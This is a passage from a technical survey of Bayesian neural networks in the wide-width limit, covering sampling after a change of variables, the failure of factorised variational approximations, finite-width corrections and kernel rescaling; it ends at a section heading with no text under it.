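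In the running example at T = 0.1, the divergence falls from 8.35 nats to less than 0.001 at width 100. A label of 1 is a favourable case, because the evidence hardly depends on small changes in K̂. With a label of 3, the divergence is still about 0.03 nats at width 1,000. More training examples make the evidence more sensitive to the kernel, so the width that counts as large depends on the dataset.

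The change of variables also works in reverse, giving approximate posterior samples without a Markov chain. We draw W and z from standard Gaussians and set b = μ + Σ^(1/2)z, which means drawing the hidden layers from the prior and then sampling the output weights given the labels. For a finite network, weighting each draw in proportion to Z(K̂) corrects the remaining error, but a few draws will dominate the average if Z(K̂) varies widely.

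Hron and colleagues show that standardising the input weights instead of the output weights would work for a linear network with one hidden layer, where the two layers play the same role, but not for a nonlinear one.

### Sampling in the new variables

When the network is too narrow for direct draws, we can run noisy gradient flow on z and W. The training equation becomes

dz = −Tz dt + √(2T) dB,

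dW = −TW dt + T∇ ln Z(K̂) dt + √(2T) dB.

The variable z no longer interacts with the other variables, and the labels enter only through the gradient of ln Z(K̂). Hron and colleagues prove that this gradient tends to zero in probability under the posterior. Their result does not exclude rare regions with badly behaved gradients where a sampler could spend a long time, but they did not see this in their experiments.

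Sampling is faster in the new variables because the steps can be larger. In the original variables of the running example, the largest stable step is about 1, so at T = 0.01 the weights need about 1/T = 100 steps to lose their dependence on their starting values. In the new variables, the curvature is close to T in every direction, so the step can be of order 1/T and a few steps are enough. For linear models and a sampler with momentum, Hron and colleagues estimate that the step can be larger by a factor of about √n/σ, which is 160 for n = 256 examples and σ = 0.1.

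Each step needs extra linear algebra. They compute the Cholesky factor U, an upper triangular matrix with UᵀU = σ²I + ΨᵀΨ, and use

b = U⁻¹((Uᵀ)⁻¹Ψᵀy + σz).

This change of variables differs slightly from the one with Σ^(1/2), but it also gives b the correct mean and covariance. The diagonal of U gives the determinant in Z(K̂) with almost no extra computation. The computation grows as the cube of the width of the last hidden layer or, in an alternative form, as the cube of the number of examples. In the paper's timings, a step took at most 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

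They tested the method on CIFAR-10 images, treating the ten classes as numerical targets with σ = 0.1. They sampled using Langevin dynamics with momentum. They omitted the accept-or-reject correction but chose settings for which the average acceptance probability would have exceeded 98%. They tuned the step size and friction separately for the original and the transformed variables. To measure sampling speed, they computed the effective sample size for 100 random projections of the weights and of the outputs at 5,000 test images.

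The main experiment used 256 images and fully connected networks with three hidden layers, at widths from 32 to 1,024. Each chain ran for three million steps. The transformed sampler was faster at every width, by a factor that grew to about 50 at width 1,024. Once the width exceeded the number of images, networks saved 25 steps apart were nearly independent.

| Network | Training images | Gain in effective sample size per step |
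|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 256 | up to 50 times |
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 1,024 | about 10 times |
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 10,240 | about 10 times |
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 40,960 | about 10 times |
| Residual, 128 to 512 channels | 1,024 | at least 10 times |
| Residual, 128 to 512 channels | 10,240 | none |

The gain of about 10 times at 40,960 images is surprising, because the dataset is 40 times larger than the width and the theorem gives no reason to expect a gain there. The gain reached 200 times for the slowest projections. R-hat over three chains supports the result, since its square came close to 1 in the new variables while it was still of order 100 in the original ones.

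The residual network is an image classifier with 20 layers and no normalisation layers. Hron and colleagues offer two explanations for its failure at 10,240 images, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The dataset was 80 times larger than the narrowest layer, so the network may have been too far from the Gaussian-process limit. Alternatively, both chains may still have been far from equilibrium after three million steps, in which case their effective sample sizes mean little.

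At finite width, depth can also cause metastability, in which a chain stays for a long time in one part of the posterior before moving to another. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* reports this in networks with more than five hidden layers. The convergence theorem does not exclude it, because the theorem concerns infinite width at fixed depth.

### Proposals that preserve the prior

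An accept-or-reject sampler usually needs smaller steps as the number of weights grows. For example, a random walk might propose v = u + βξ, where u is the current list of k weights and ξ is standard Gaussian. The proposal raises the sum of squared weights by about β²k, which lowers the log prior density by about β²k/2. With k = 100,000 and β = 0.1, the drop is about 500, and the sampler rejects almost every proposal.

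The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson method (pCN) shrinks the current weights slightly before adding the noise:

v = √(1 − β²) u + βξ.

If u is standard Gaussian, then v has variance (1 − β²) + β² = 1 and is standard Gaussian too. The prior therefore cancels from the acceptance probability, which becomes min(1, ℓ(v)/ℓ(u)), where ℓ is the likelihood. Such methods are called function-space samplers because they are still well defined for infinitely many variables.

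Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, applied this method after the change of variables. The evidence Z(K̂) then plays the role of the likelihood, so the acceptance probability is

min(1, Z(K̂_new)/Z(K̂_old)).

As the width grows, both kernels approach K and the ratio approaches 1. They proved that the acceptance probability tends to 1 for any fixed β below 1. In the running example at T = 0.1 and width 100, the acceptance probability is about 99%, even for proposals almost independent of the current weights. They proved the same limit for pCNL, a version that adds the gradient of the log-likelihood to the proposal, and for a pCN sampler that moves only W and draws z afresh.

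A high acceptance rate does not guarantee fast sampling, because β also sets how far each proposal moves. If the sampler accepts every proposal, the weights lose their dependence on their starting values in about 2/β² steps, which is 50 for β = 0.2 and 20,000 for β = 0.01. Large width helps because it allows β to stay large.

Pezzetti and colleagues compared the samplers on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using networks with one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units. All the samplers used the transformed variables and ran for one million steps. At fixed β, the acceptance rate and effective sample size of pCN rose with width, while those of Langevin dynamics with momentum fell. At β = 0.01, successive samples of both pCN and pCNL were highly correlated, as expected. pCNL did much better than pCN in the narrower networks, but its advantage nearly disappeared in the widest ones. They therefore recommend pCN,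 which needs no gradients, for very wide networks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Langevin dynamics, because all the samplers used the same β and a Langevin sampler needs a smaller step as the width grows. When Hron and colleagues tuned the step at each width, Langevin sampling in the transformed variables improved as the network grew.

*Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) changes the prior instead of the variables. Under its prior, the squares of all the weights have a finite sum even at infinite width. The weights then form an ordinary point in an infinite-dimensional space, the setting pCNL was designed for, so pCNL can sample them directly. However, the units are no longer interchangeable, so the model differs from the one that standard weight decay gives.

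### Why factorised approximations fail

A factorised approximation is cheaper than sampling, and people often use it for large networks. The usual way to fit one is to choose the product q of independent Gaussians that minimises

E_q[L]/T + KL(q‖prior),

which is equivalent to minimising the divergence from q to the posterior.

A factorised approximation treats the weights as independent, so it omits the covariances that carry the information in a wide network. In the running example with N = 1,000 and T = 0.1, even when the input weights are fixed, the best factorised approximation has an output variance of about 0.95 at the training input instead of 0.091, although its mean of 0.909 is correct. When the input weights are random as well, the mean can also be wrong. The exact posterior mean of bⱼ given wⱼ is proportional to φ(wⱼ·x), but a factorised approximation must give bⱼ the same mean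 for every wⱼ. For an odd activation such as tanh, positive and negative values of φ(wⱼ·x) are equally likely under the prior, so the best common mean is zero.

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for odd activations of bounded slope and any fixed depth, the predictions of the best factorised approximation converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The argument is short for one hidden layer without biases, f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), when φ has slope at most 1 and x has length 1.

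1. By independence, the mean output is (1/√N) Σⱼ E[bⱼ] E[φ(wⱼ·x)].
2. Since φ is odd, E[φ(wⱼ·x)] is zero when wⱼ has mean zero, and otherwise its size is at most the length of that mean.
3. The mean output is therefore at most 1/√N times the product of the lengths of the two vectors of means, one for each layer. This product is at most KL(q‖prior), because the divergence includes half the sum of the squared means.
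4. The best q must do at least as well as the prior itself, so KL(q‖prior) is at most E₀[L]/T, which does not grow with the width.

For label 1 and T = 0.1, the divergence is at most 10 and the mean output is at most 10/√N, which is 0.1 at width 10,000. A similar bound shows that the variance approaches its prior value as the width grows. In this limit the approximation fits the labels no better than the prior does, so the divergence must tend to zero.

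Coker and colleagues say their general bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size, but the effect appeared at smaller widths than the bounds require. With two training labels of −1 and 1, the mean was within about 0.01 of the prior mean at widths above 1,000. On datasets including one of concrete measurements, the prediction error of tanh networks increased with width.

The theorem does not cover the ReLU, whose average output is positive. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a ReLU network with a factorised approximation keeps a mean that depends on the data at any width. The running example shows how. Raising every output weight by m/√N adds 0.564m to the mean output and only m²/2 to the divergence. At T = 0.1 the best choice of m gives a limiting mean of

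0.318/(0.318 + 0.1) = 0.761.

However, this is the prediction for every input of length 1, and the variance stays at its prior value of 1 everywhere. The approximation has learned a constant and nothing about direction:

| Input | Exact mean | Factorised mean | Exact variance | Factorised variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input x | 0.909 | 0.761 | 0.091 | 1 |
| Test input, at 60 degrees | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.663 | 1 |
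| Opposite input −x | 0 | 0.761 | 1 | 1 |

If two inputs of equal length had labels 1 and −1, even the constant would be zero. This is consistent with Coker and colleagues' results on their two-point dataset, where the ReLU network also stayed close to the prior. On their other datasets, the ReLU network's distance to the prior showed no clear trend, but its fit to the data got worse with width.

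### Tempering a factorised approximation

Lowering the temperature by likelihood tempering might compensate for this return to the prior. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa work out how fast the temperature must fall. They study linear networks with one hidden layer and multiply the label-noise variance by τ/N^c, where τ and c are positive constants. They aim to recover the exact posterior at the original noise level.

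As the temperature is lowered, the mean responds before the variance does. Changing the mean function by order one adds at least order √N to KL(q‖prior) but improves the fit only by order one, so the temperature must fall as N^(−1/2) before the mean can move. In the best approximation, a single unit then produces the whole mean, and all the others keep means of zero. The variance of the output is spread over all N units, each of which affects the fit by order 1/N. Narrowing the units' distributions noticeably therefore requires a likelihood N times stronger, which means c = 1. By then the mean has moved past the exact posterior mean to the least-squares prediction, which fits the data without influence from the prior.

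Their simulation used 40 examples with two inputs each and widths up to 2²⁸, about 268 million. The limiting predictions at one test input were:

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.026 | 0.25 |
| Factorised, c below ½ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Factorised, c = ½, τ chosen to match the mean | 1.026 | 0.5 |
| Factorised, c between ½ and 1 | 2.051 | 0.5 |
| Factorised, c = 1, τ chosen to match the variance | 2.051 | 0.25 |
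| Factorised, c above 1 | 2.051 | 0 |

No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance. Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out that earlier proposals used temperatures of order 1/N. In this setting, such temperatures can at best recover the variance, while the mean is already the least-squares prediction. Even the τ that recovers the mean depends on the labels. The theorem covers only linear networks, and it describes the best factorised approximation, which gradient-based fitting may not find.

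For squared error, changing the variables works better than changing the temperature. As the width grows, the joint posterior of the transformed output weights z and the hidden weights W approaches a standard Gaussian, so z and W become independent in the limit. An approximation can therefore recover both the mean and the variance at the original temperature if it treats the hidden weights as independent and gives the output weights their exact Gaussian posterior given the hidden layers.

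## Correcting for finite width and judging whether the network is wide enough

The predictions of a finite-width network differ from the infinite-width formulas. For a fixed dataset, the difference shrinks as 1/N, where N is the width, and we can calculate its leading term. This calculation becomes unreliable when the dataset is about as large as the width, and a different limit then gives a better approximation.

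### The leading correction for a fixed dataset

In a Gaussian process with mean zero, the kernel determines every other average. For example, the average product of the outputs at four inputs is K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃, with one term for each way of pairing the inputs. The fourth cumulant is the difference between the true average and this sum. For a network with one hidden layer and output weights of variance c/N, Naveh and colleagues write it as U/N, where

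U(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = c² × the sum over the three pairings of (E[φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄] − E[φ₁φ₂] E[φ₃φ₄]),

and φᵢ is short for φ(w·xᵢ). Each of the N independent units contributes an amount of order 1/N², so the total is of order 1/N. The sixth cumulant is of order 1/N² and does not matter yet. In the running example, U = 15 when all four inputs are the training input, in agreement with the excess kurtosis of 15/N found earlier. In a deeper network, the non-Gaussian outputs of one layer also change the kernel of the next by an amount of order 1/N.

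Conditioning this slightly non-Gaussian prior on the labels gives the correction to the posterior mean at a test input x′:

(1/6N) Σᵢⱼₖ Ũᵢⱼₖ (ỹᵢỹⱼỹₖ − 3 [(K + T·I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ ỹₖ), with ỹ = (K + T·I)⁻¹y.

The sum runs over the training inputs. The factor Ũᵢⱼₖ is U(x′, xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) minus the value that Gaussian-process regression predicts for it from the values of U at the training inputs. The correction is therefore small wherever this prediction is accurate.

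The part of the correction that is linear in the labels acts like a fixed change to the kernel. The cubic part has no counterpart at infinite width, where doubling all the labels exactly doubles the mean. Both parts come from the randomness of the empirical kernel K̂. Given K̂, the prediction is linear in the labels. The posterior also weights each kernel by its evidence Z(K̂), whose exponent is quadratic in the labels, and multiplying the linear prediction by this quadratic term gives the cubic part. The linear part comes from the determinant in the evidence and from the difference between averaging predictions over random kernels and predicting with the average kernel.

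The variance also changes, by

(1/2N) Σᵢⱼ Ũ′ᵢⱼ (ỹᵢỹⱼ − [(K + T·I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ),

where Ũ′ is a similar remainder with the test input in two of the four places. The error bars of a finite network therefore depend on the labels. For the running example at T = 0.1 and N = 100, the formulas give:

| Prediction at x′ | Infinite width | Correction at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, label 1 | 0.554 | +0.001 |
| Variance, label 1 | 0.663 | −0.001 |
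| Mean, label 3 | 1.661 | −0.009 |
| Variance, label 3 | 0.663 | +0.085 |

A label of 3 is improbable under a prior with an output variance of 1. It raises the variance by 13% but changes the mean by only about 0.5%.

### How one label changes the hidden layer

A linear network with one hidden layer and one training input shows what happens inside the network. Let the input have length 1, and let the output weights have variance 1/N. The empirical kernel K̂ is then the average of N squared standard Gaussians, with mean 1 and variance 2/N. Reweighting by the evidence shifts its mean by this variance times the slope of ln Z, which gives

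shift ≈ (1/N) [y²/(1 + σ²)² − 1/(1 + σ²)].

At N = 100 and σ² = 0.1, the shift is −0.0008 for label 1 and 0.065 for label 3. It is positive whenever y² exceeds 1 + σ², its expected value under the prior and label noise. A label larger than expected strengthens the hidden units' response to its input, and a smaller one weakens it slightly. The ReLU network of the running example has a kernel variance of 5/N instead of 2/N, so its shifts are 2.5 times as large.

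If the linear network has several training inputs and little label noise, the entry of the kernel for inputs i and j shifts by about

(yᵢyⱼ − Kᵢⱼ)/N.

The first term makes inputs with similar labels more alike in the hidden layer and separates inputs with opposite labels, which is a simple case of feature learning. This term vanishes as N grows. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that at infinite width the posterior of the hidden representations equals their prior, and describes finite width as a cure for this. Finite width also makes the outputs of a multi-output network depend on each other, while in the infinite-width limit they are independent.

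### Testing the correction with trained networks

Naveh and colleagues tested these predictions with noisy full-batch training, averaging the outputs over time and over independent runs. Their fully connected networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 110 examples of a quadratic function of 16 inputs, with a label-noise variance of 0.2. The researchers deliberately used too few examples to determine the function's 136 free coefficients, because any reasonable theory would have agreed with networks that had learned the function perfectly. The average outputs were much closer to the infinite-width prediction than to the true function.

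The runs lasted two million steps, although the training loss usually levelled off after about 10,000. For both ReLU and quadratic activations, the mean squared distance between the average outputs and the infinite-width prediction fell as 1/N² above about 500 units, as expected if the difference falls as 1/N. For the quadratic activation, adding the correction reduced the squared distance by more than a factor of ten. Below about 100 units, the correction made the prediction worse, because terms of order 1/N² and higher were too large to ignore.

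The comparison assumes that averages over a run equal posterior averages. Nobody has proved this for these networks, but two measurements support it. The outputs lost their correlation with earlier values considerably faster than the weights did. At width 200, the variance of the time-averaged outputs was also inversely proportional to the averaging time, as expected for a process without very long memory. Neither measurement rules out a region of weight space that no run reached. The close agreement between theory and simulation is stronger evidence that the assumption holds, at least for the average outputs.

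The correction also depends on the number of examples, n. In their calculations for a quadratic target, it first grew in proportion to n, reached a maximum, and then fell as 1/n. In their large-n formula, the correction depends on the target only through the error of the infinite-width prediction, so it is zero when that prediction is exact. These calculations keep the input dimension and the label noise fixed while n grows. If each new example brings new information instead, a larger dataset makes finite width more important.

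### When the dataset is as large as the width

The theorem of Hron and colleagues fixes the dataset before the width goes to infinity, so it does not cover n comparable to N. In the kernel shift above, each entry of the kernel matrix still moves by only about 1/N, but the changes yᵢyⱼ/N add up along the label vector y. They raise the variance in that direction by ‖y‖²/N, which is about n/N for labels of order one. In a network with one hidden layer, the matrix K̂ also has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so for n above N it cannot be close to an invertible K, even if its individual entries are accurate.

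One can instead let n and N grow together at a fixed ratio, which physicists call the proportional limit. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) solved this case for linear networks by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. With one hidden layer, the main argument takes only a few steps.

1. Write the outputs at the training inputs as f = Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ lists the values of hidden unit j at all n inputs. Under the prior, each hⱼ is Gaussian with covariance K.
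2. If we fix the output weights, f is Gaussian with covariance qK, where q = Σⱼ aⱼ².
3. Under the prior, q has mean 1 and variance 2/N. A finite linear network is therefore a Gaussian process with a random overall scale.
4. The posterior density of q is proportional to its prior density, roughly q^(N/2) exp(−Nq/2), times the evidence Z(qK).

The logarithm of the prior density is proportional to N, and the logarithm of the evidence is a sum over the n label patterns. For fixed n, the prior wins and q tends to 1. If n grows in proportion to N, the two balance at another value of q. Setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives the self-consistency equation

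q = 1 + (1/N) Σᵢ [ qλᵢcᵢ²/(qλᵢ + T)² − qλᵢ/(qλᵢ + T) ].

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K, and cᵢ is the component of the labels along eigenvector i. The unknown q appears on both sides, but the equation is easy to solve numerically. The predictions then come from the usual regression formulas with qK in place of K.

*A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* extends this result to nonlinear networks, with the NNGP kernel as K. The values φ(wⱼ·x) of a nonlinear unit are not jointly Gaussian, but the derivation needs only weighted sums of them over the training inputs. If there are many weakly correlated inputs, such a sum is approximately Gaussian by a central limit theorem over inputs, rather than over hidden units as in Neal's argument. The simple form of the equation applies to activations with zero average output, such as erf. The ReLU needs an extra term.

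In the limit of zero temperature the equation is quadratic in q, with the solution

q = ½ [1 − n/N + √((1 − n/N)² + 4sn/N)], where s = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

The number s measures how large the labels are compared with what the prior predicts. It averages 1 if the labels come from the prior.

| Scale factor q | n/N = 0.01 | n/N = 0.1 | n/N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.927 | 0.5 |
| s = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
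| s = 4 | 1.029 | 1.226 | 2 |

At zero temperature, multiplying the kernel by q multiplies the variance by q and leaves the mean prediction unchanged. At a positive temperature T, the mean prediction also changes, to that of an infinitely wide network at temperature T/q.

In deeper networks, each hidden layer has its own scale factor. With ReLU, these factors change only the overall scale of the final kernel, because a ReLU layer passes on any rescaling of its input. With erf, the lower layers' factors also change the kernel's shape. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* finds that, for fully connected networks, one number per layer is enough even when learning strongly changes the hidden representations. Convolutional networks need local rescaling, because different parts of the image can gain or lose importance separately.

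### Tests across temperatures and widths

*Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* compares the rescaled kernel's predictions with the results of noisy training on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. The networks had one hidden layer and erf activation. One set of experiments increased n and N together, keeping n/N at ¼, and another kept n at 1,000 and varied the width, both at three temperatures. The predicted test losses agreed closely with the measured ones, apart from small deviations in the narrowest networks, where a theory for large n and N should be least accurate.

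The theory also predicted a less obvious effect, that the better of two temperatures can depend on the width. On CIFAR-10, T = 0.03 gave a lower test loss at some widths and T = 0.1 at others, whereas on the digits lowering T always reduced the test loss. Strengthening the weight decay of the output layer reduced the test loss at every width tested, and with strong decay the loss hardly depended on width. These comparisons are indirect evidence for the rescaling, because they concern test losses and not the kernels.

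For deeper networks, *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* reports that the theory agrees very well overall with sampled networks of about ten layers and about a thousand examples, though with two kinds of systematic deviation. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* notes that its zero-temperature results assume the network can fit every label, so they should not apply when n is far larger than N.

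### Depth times examples divided by width

A useful first estimate of whether a network is wide enough is the ratio

r = (number of hidden layers × number of examples) / width.

Deep linear networks show where it comes from. Each hidden layer multiplies the kernel by a random factor of variance about 2/N, so with H hidden layers the variance is about 2H/N. The n labels then shift the scale by an amount proportional to n times this variance. At low temperature the result is

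q ≈ 1 + r(s − 1).

Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, found that the same ratio r governs nonlinear networks with activation φ(t) = t + ψt³/(3H), which becomes closer to linear as layers are added. Without such an adjustment, the outputs of a very deep network degenerate. When the width is much larger than both the depth and the dataset, inference reduces to a fixed kernel. When r is small but not negligible, the kernel depends on the data, and they interpret r as the effective depth of the posterior. If the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, the leading correction is the same as for a deep linear network on transformed inputs. If a few directions dominate the inputs, the network also rescales each input according to how strongly it overlaps with those directions.

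In *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, Hanin and Jiang (2026) justify the ratio more rigorously, for any positive temperature and for both smooth and ReLU-like activations. They describe the kernel as a random process that evolves from layer to layer, with r as the total elapsed time. They also find that a larger r always raises the evidence for linear networks, but that for ReLU-like networks with nearly orthogonal inputs, the effect depends on the labels. The layers make all the inputs more alike, so depth suits labels that mostly share a sign. With equal numbers of labels 1 and −1, a kernel value of 1 for each input and no label noise, more depth lowers the evidence.

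The ratio r agrees roughly with the simulations of Naveh and colleagues. With one hidden layer and 110 examples, r was 0.22 at 500 units, where the 1/N behaviour began, and 1.1 at 100 units, where the correction stopped helping. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units trained on 50,000 images has r = 150, and would need 1.5 million units per layer to reduce r to 0.1.

A network looks much closer to the infinite-width limit if we check only its prior. In *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019), the corrections to the prior stay small as long as the depth is far below the width, whatever the number of examples. For a single input, the corrected theory matched the output distribution of random networks down to widths of about 10 units for linear networks and 30 for ReLU networks. So a Gaussian-looking histogram of random networks' outputs is poor evidence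 that the posterior is close to its limit.

The ratio r can also be misleading in either direction:

- **Label noise reduces the effect.** The sum of the fractions λᵢ/(λᵢ + T) is the effective number of label patterns that the network fits, and it is a better measure than n. With both inputs of the running example labelled, it is 1.74 at T = 0.1 and 0.90 at T = 1.
- **A good prior reduces it too.** If the labels come from the prior, the terms in the self-consistency equation average to zero, and q typically differs from 1 only by an amount of order √n/N.
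- **Several outputs increase it.** Each output provides separate evidence about the same hidden layer, so ten outputs can shift the kernel about ten times as much. In *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021), the number of outputs grows with the width, so that this effect survives in the limit.
- **Nearly dependent inputs can increase it.** Hanin and Zlokapa show that if some training inputs are close to combinations of others, a small r no longer guarantees a fixed kernel.

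If r is far below 1 and neither of the last two conditions applies, the infinite-width formulas should be accurate. Otherwise, one can compute the eigenvalues of the NNGP kernel and solve for q. One can also test the width directly by training networks of widths N and 2N, with the output decay proportional to width and a step size small enough for both. If the error falls as 1/N, the difference between their average predictions equals the wider network's distance from the infinite-width limit.

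### Proofs, conjectures and approximations

These results rest on very different kinds of argument.

| Source | What grows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hron and colleagues | Width, with the data fixed | Proof |
| Naveh and colleagues | First order in 1/N, with the data fixed | Formal expansion, tested by simulation |
| Li and Sompolinsky | Width and dataset together, linear networks | Exact by the methods of statistical physics; the ReLU extension is heuristic |
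| *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* | Width and dataset together, nonlinear networks | Conjectured exact for one hidden layer, approximate for more |
| Hanin and Zlokapa | Width, depth, dataset and input dimension together | Physics-style expansion |
| Hanin and Jiang | Width and depth first, then the dataset | Proof of the first limit; expansion for small r |

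The conjecture for one hidden layer depends on the central limit theorem over examples. The theorem's known conditions limit how strongly the training inputs can be correlated. For random inputs and activations such as erf or the ReLU, the theorem is guaranteed to hold only if n grows no faster than the square root of the input dimension. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* argues that this limit is too pessimistic, because direct calculations for a linear and a quadratic activation work for n proportional to the input dimension. For more hidden layers, the derivation makes two further approximations by applying the Gaussian assumption again at every layer and ignoring correlations between units in the same layer.

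Hanin and Jiang let the width and depth go to infinity for a fixed number of examples, and only then increase that number. Earlier work suggests that the order of these steps does not matter, but Hanin and Jiang do not prove it. Their analysis and that of Hanin and Zlokapa both require fewer examples than input dimensions, which means fewer than 784 images for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Applying r to most practical datasets is therefore an extrapolation.

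### When narrower networks predict better

If the labels came from the infinite-width prior with the assumed noise, no finite network could have a lower expected squared error than the Gaussian process. Finite networks can do better only when this prior is wrong. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* lists several studies in which they did. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, argues that a finite network can adapt its kernel when the model does not match the data, whereas an infinite Bayesian network cannot. For the same reason, an infinite Bayesian network cannot transfer a representation learned on one task to another.

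The gain from finite width can come simply from a better scale. At zero temperature and with one hidden layer, the expected test error of a single sampled network is the squared error of the mean prediction plus q times the infinite-width variance. Finite width therefore helps when s is below 1 and hurts when s is above 1. In *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, this rule correctly predicted whether the test loss would rise or fall with width. In the experiments at T = 0.03 and above, finite networks also did better than the infinite-width limit on the digits and worse on CIFAR-10.

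The same criterion applies to deeper ReLU networks close to the limit. With 100 examples and n/N = 0.1, finite networks had an advantage only on the digits, and only with fewer than three hidden layers. In these networks, s grows quickly with depth because each ReLU layer shrinks the kernel. Even with the usual doubling of the weight variance, the kernel matrix would become nearly singular as the inputs grew more correlated.

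This kind of advantage has little practical value. Averaging the predictions of many sampled networks removes the variance anyway, and the mean is the same at every width. Multiplying the prior variance of an infinitely wide network's output weights by q also gives the same benefit. With one hidden layer, a narrow network's advantage of this kind comes from a better prior scale rather than better features.

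A network with several parallel branches can gain more. In *When Narrower Is Better*, Zhang and Sompolinsky (2024) studied networks whose output is a sum of independent linear branches, each with its own hidden layer. In their main example, the inputs are nodes of a graph, and each branch averages over a neighbourhood of a different size. Each branch has its own kernel and scale factor, and the relative sizes of these factors affect the mean prediction. The prior keeps the factors equal in wide networks, but in very narrow ones the labels determine them, and they take the values that maximise the evidence.

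To test this, they generated labels from a teacher network with two branches of different strength. A student with 4 hidden units per branch recovered the strengths of both branches, whereas a student with 1,024 units gave them nearly equal weight. The squared error of the mean prediction rose with width, but the variance fell with width when the prior variance was small, so the best width depended on which effect was larger. On Cora, a dataset of linked scientific papers, the error of the mean also rose with width. These branches are linear, and an infinitely wide network with a separately tuned prior variance for each branch could reach the same relative weights.

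A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere. This advantage can disappear at infinite width. Naveh and colleagues examined networks that flatten the final image features into one list instead of averaging over positions. At infinite width, such a network has the same kernel as one with a separate filter at every position, because the output weights for different positions are independent and products across positions average to zero in the kernel. The fourth cumulant contains squared outputs from pairs of positions, which are correlated only if the positions share a filter. The benefit of sharing filters therefore first appears at order 1/N, where N here is the number of channels, or different filters.

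They used the same noisy procedure to train networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. With only 10 training images, finite networks had a lower test error than their infinite-width limit, and the squared distance to the limit fell as 1/N², where N is the number of channels. With 1,000 images, the test error again rose as the widest networks approached the limit. The squared distance fell as N^(−1.77), so these networks were not quite wide enough for the leading correction to be sufficient.

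Earlier work found an accuracy gap of about 17% on CIFAR-10 between an ordinarily trained convolutional network and its infinite-width limit. Large learning rates, early stopping and selecting the best architecture could all have contributed to that gap. The noisy-training experiments rule out these causes, so they are better evidence that finite width itself can help. However, they cover only small datasets and networks without pooling, and Naveh and colleagues leave open whether the same correction helps networks that average over positions.

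## Scaling temperature and output with width so that features adapt

At standard output scaling, training does not change the hidden-layer kernel of an infinitely wide network, and the labels of a fixed dataset change the kernel of a network of finite width N by only about 1/N. For an infinitely wide network to adapt its features, both the output and the temperature must scale differently with width.

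### Why the kernel stays frozen

Take again the linear network with one hidden layer and one training input of length 1. Its empirical kernel k, an average of N squared standard Gaussians, is usually close to 1. The probability that it lies near some other value is roughly

exp(−N × ½(k − 1 − ln k)).

Moving the kernel from 1 to k lowers its log probability by ½(k − 1 − ln k) per unit. This is zero at k = 1 and 0.372 at k = 2.76, so with 1,000 units a kernel near 2.76 is less probable than a typical one by a factor of about exp(372).

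The labels cannot make up for this. The posterior multiplies the prior probability of each kernel by its evidence Z, which never exceeds 1. For a label of 3 at T = 1, the typical kernel already has ln Z = −2.6, so no other kernel can gain more than 2.6 in log probability, at any width. The possible gain is similarly bounded for any fixed dataset, but moving the kernel away from its typical value lowers its log prior probability by an amount that grows with N. In the limit, the kernel therefore keeps its typical value under the prior.

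### Changing the output and the temperature together

Mean-field output scaling makes the output an average over the units instead of a sum of order √N:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), with every weight of prior variance 1.

The random function now has a variance of order 1/N. If we also set T = τ/N for a constant τ, the likelihood becomes exp(−NL/τ), so the weight on the misfit grows in proportion to N, as does the penalty for moving the kernel. Keeping the prior variance at 1 requires γ = T, so the weight decay is also of order 1/N.

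Changing only one of the two has a different effect. For the linear network with label 3, the limits of large width are:

| Output scaling | T | Kernel k | Fitted value | Standard deviation at an input orthogonal to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Standard | 1/N | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean-field | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/√N |
| Mean-field | 1/N | 2.76 | 2.20 | 1.66/√N |

In the third row, outputs under the prior have size 1/√N and the assumed label noise is of order one, so the label is explained as noise and the network does not fit it. The kernel adapts only in the last row.

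Multiplying the outputs and labels by √N turns the setup in the last row into a standard network at T = 1 with label 3√N. The kernel changes because this label is far larger than typical outputs under the prior.

The loss gradient of each weight and the largest curvature are both of order 1/N. The step size can therefore be N times larger than in the NTK parameterisation, and the number of steps need not grow with the width. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* notes that, at mean-field scaling, this temperature also keeps the fit term of a variational objective in balance with the divergence from the prior.

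### The most probable function and kernel

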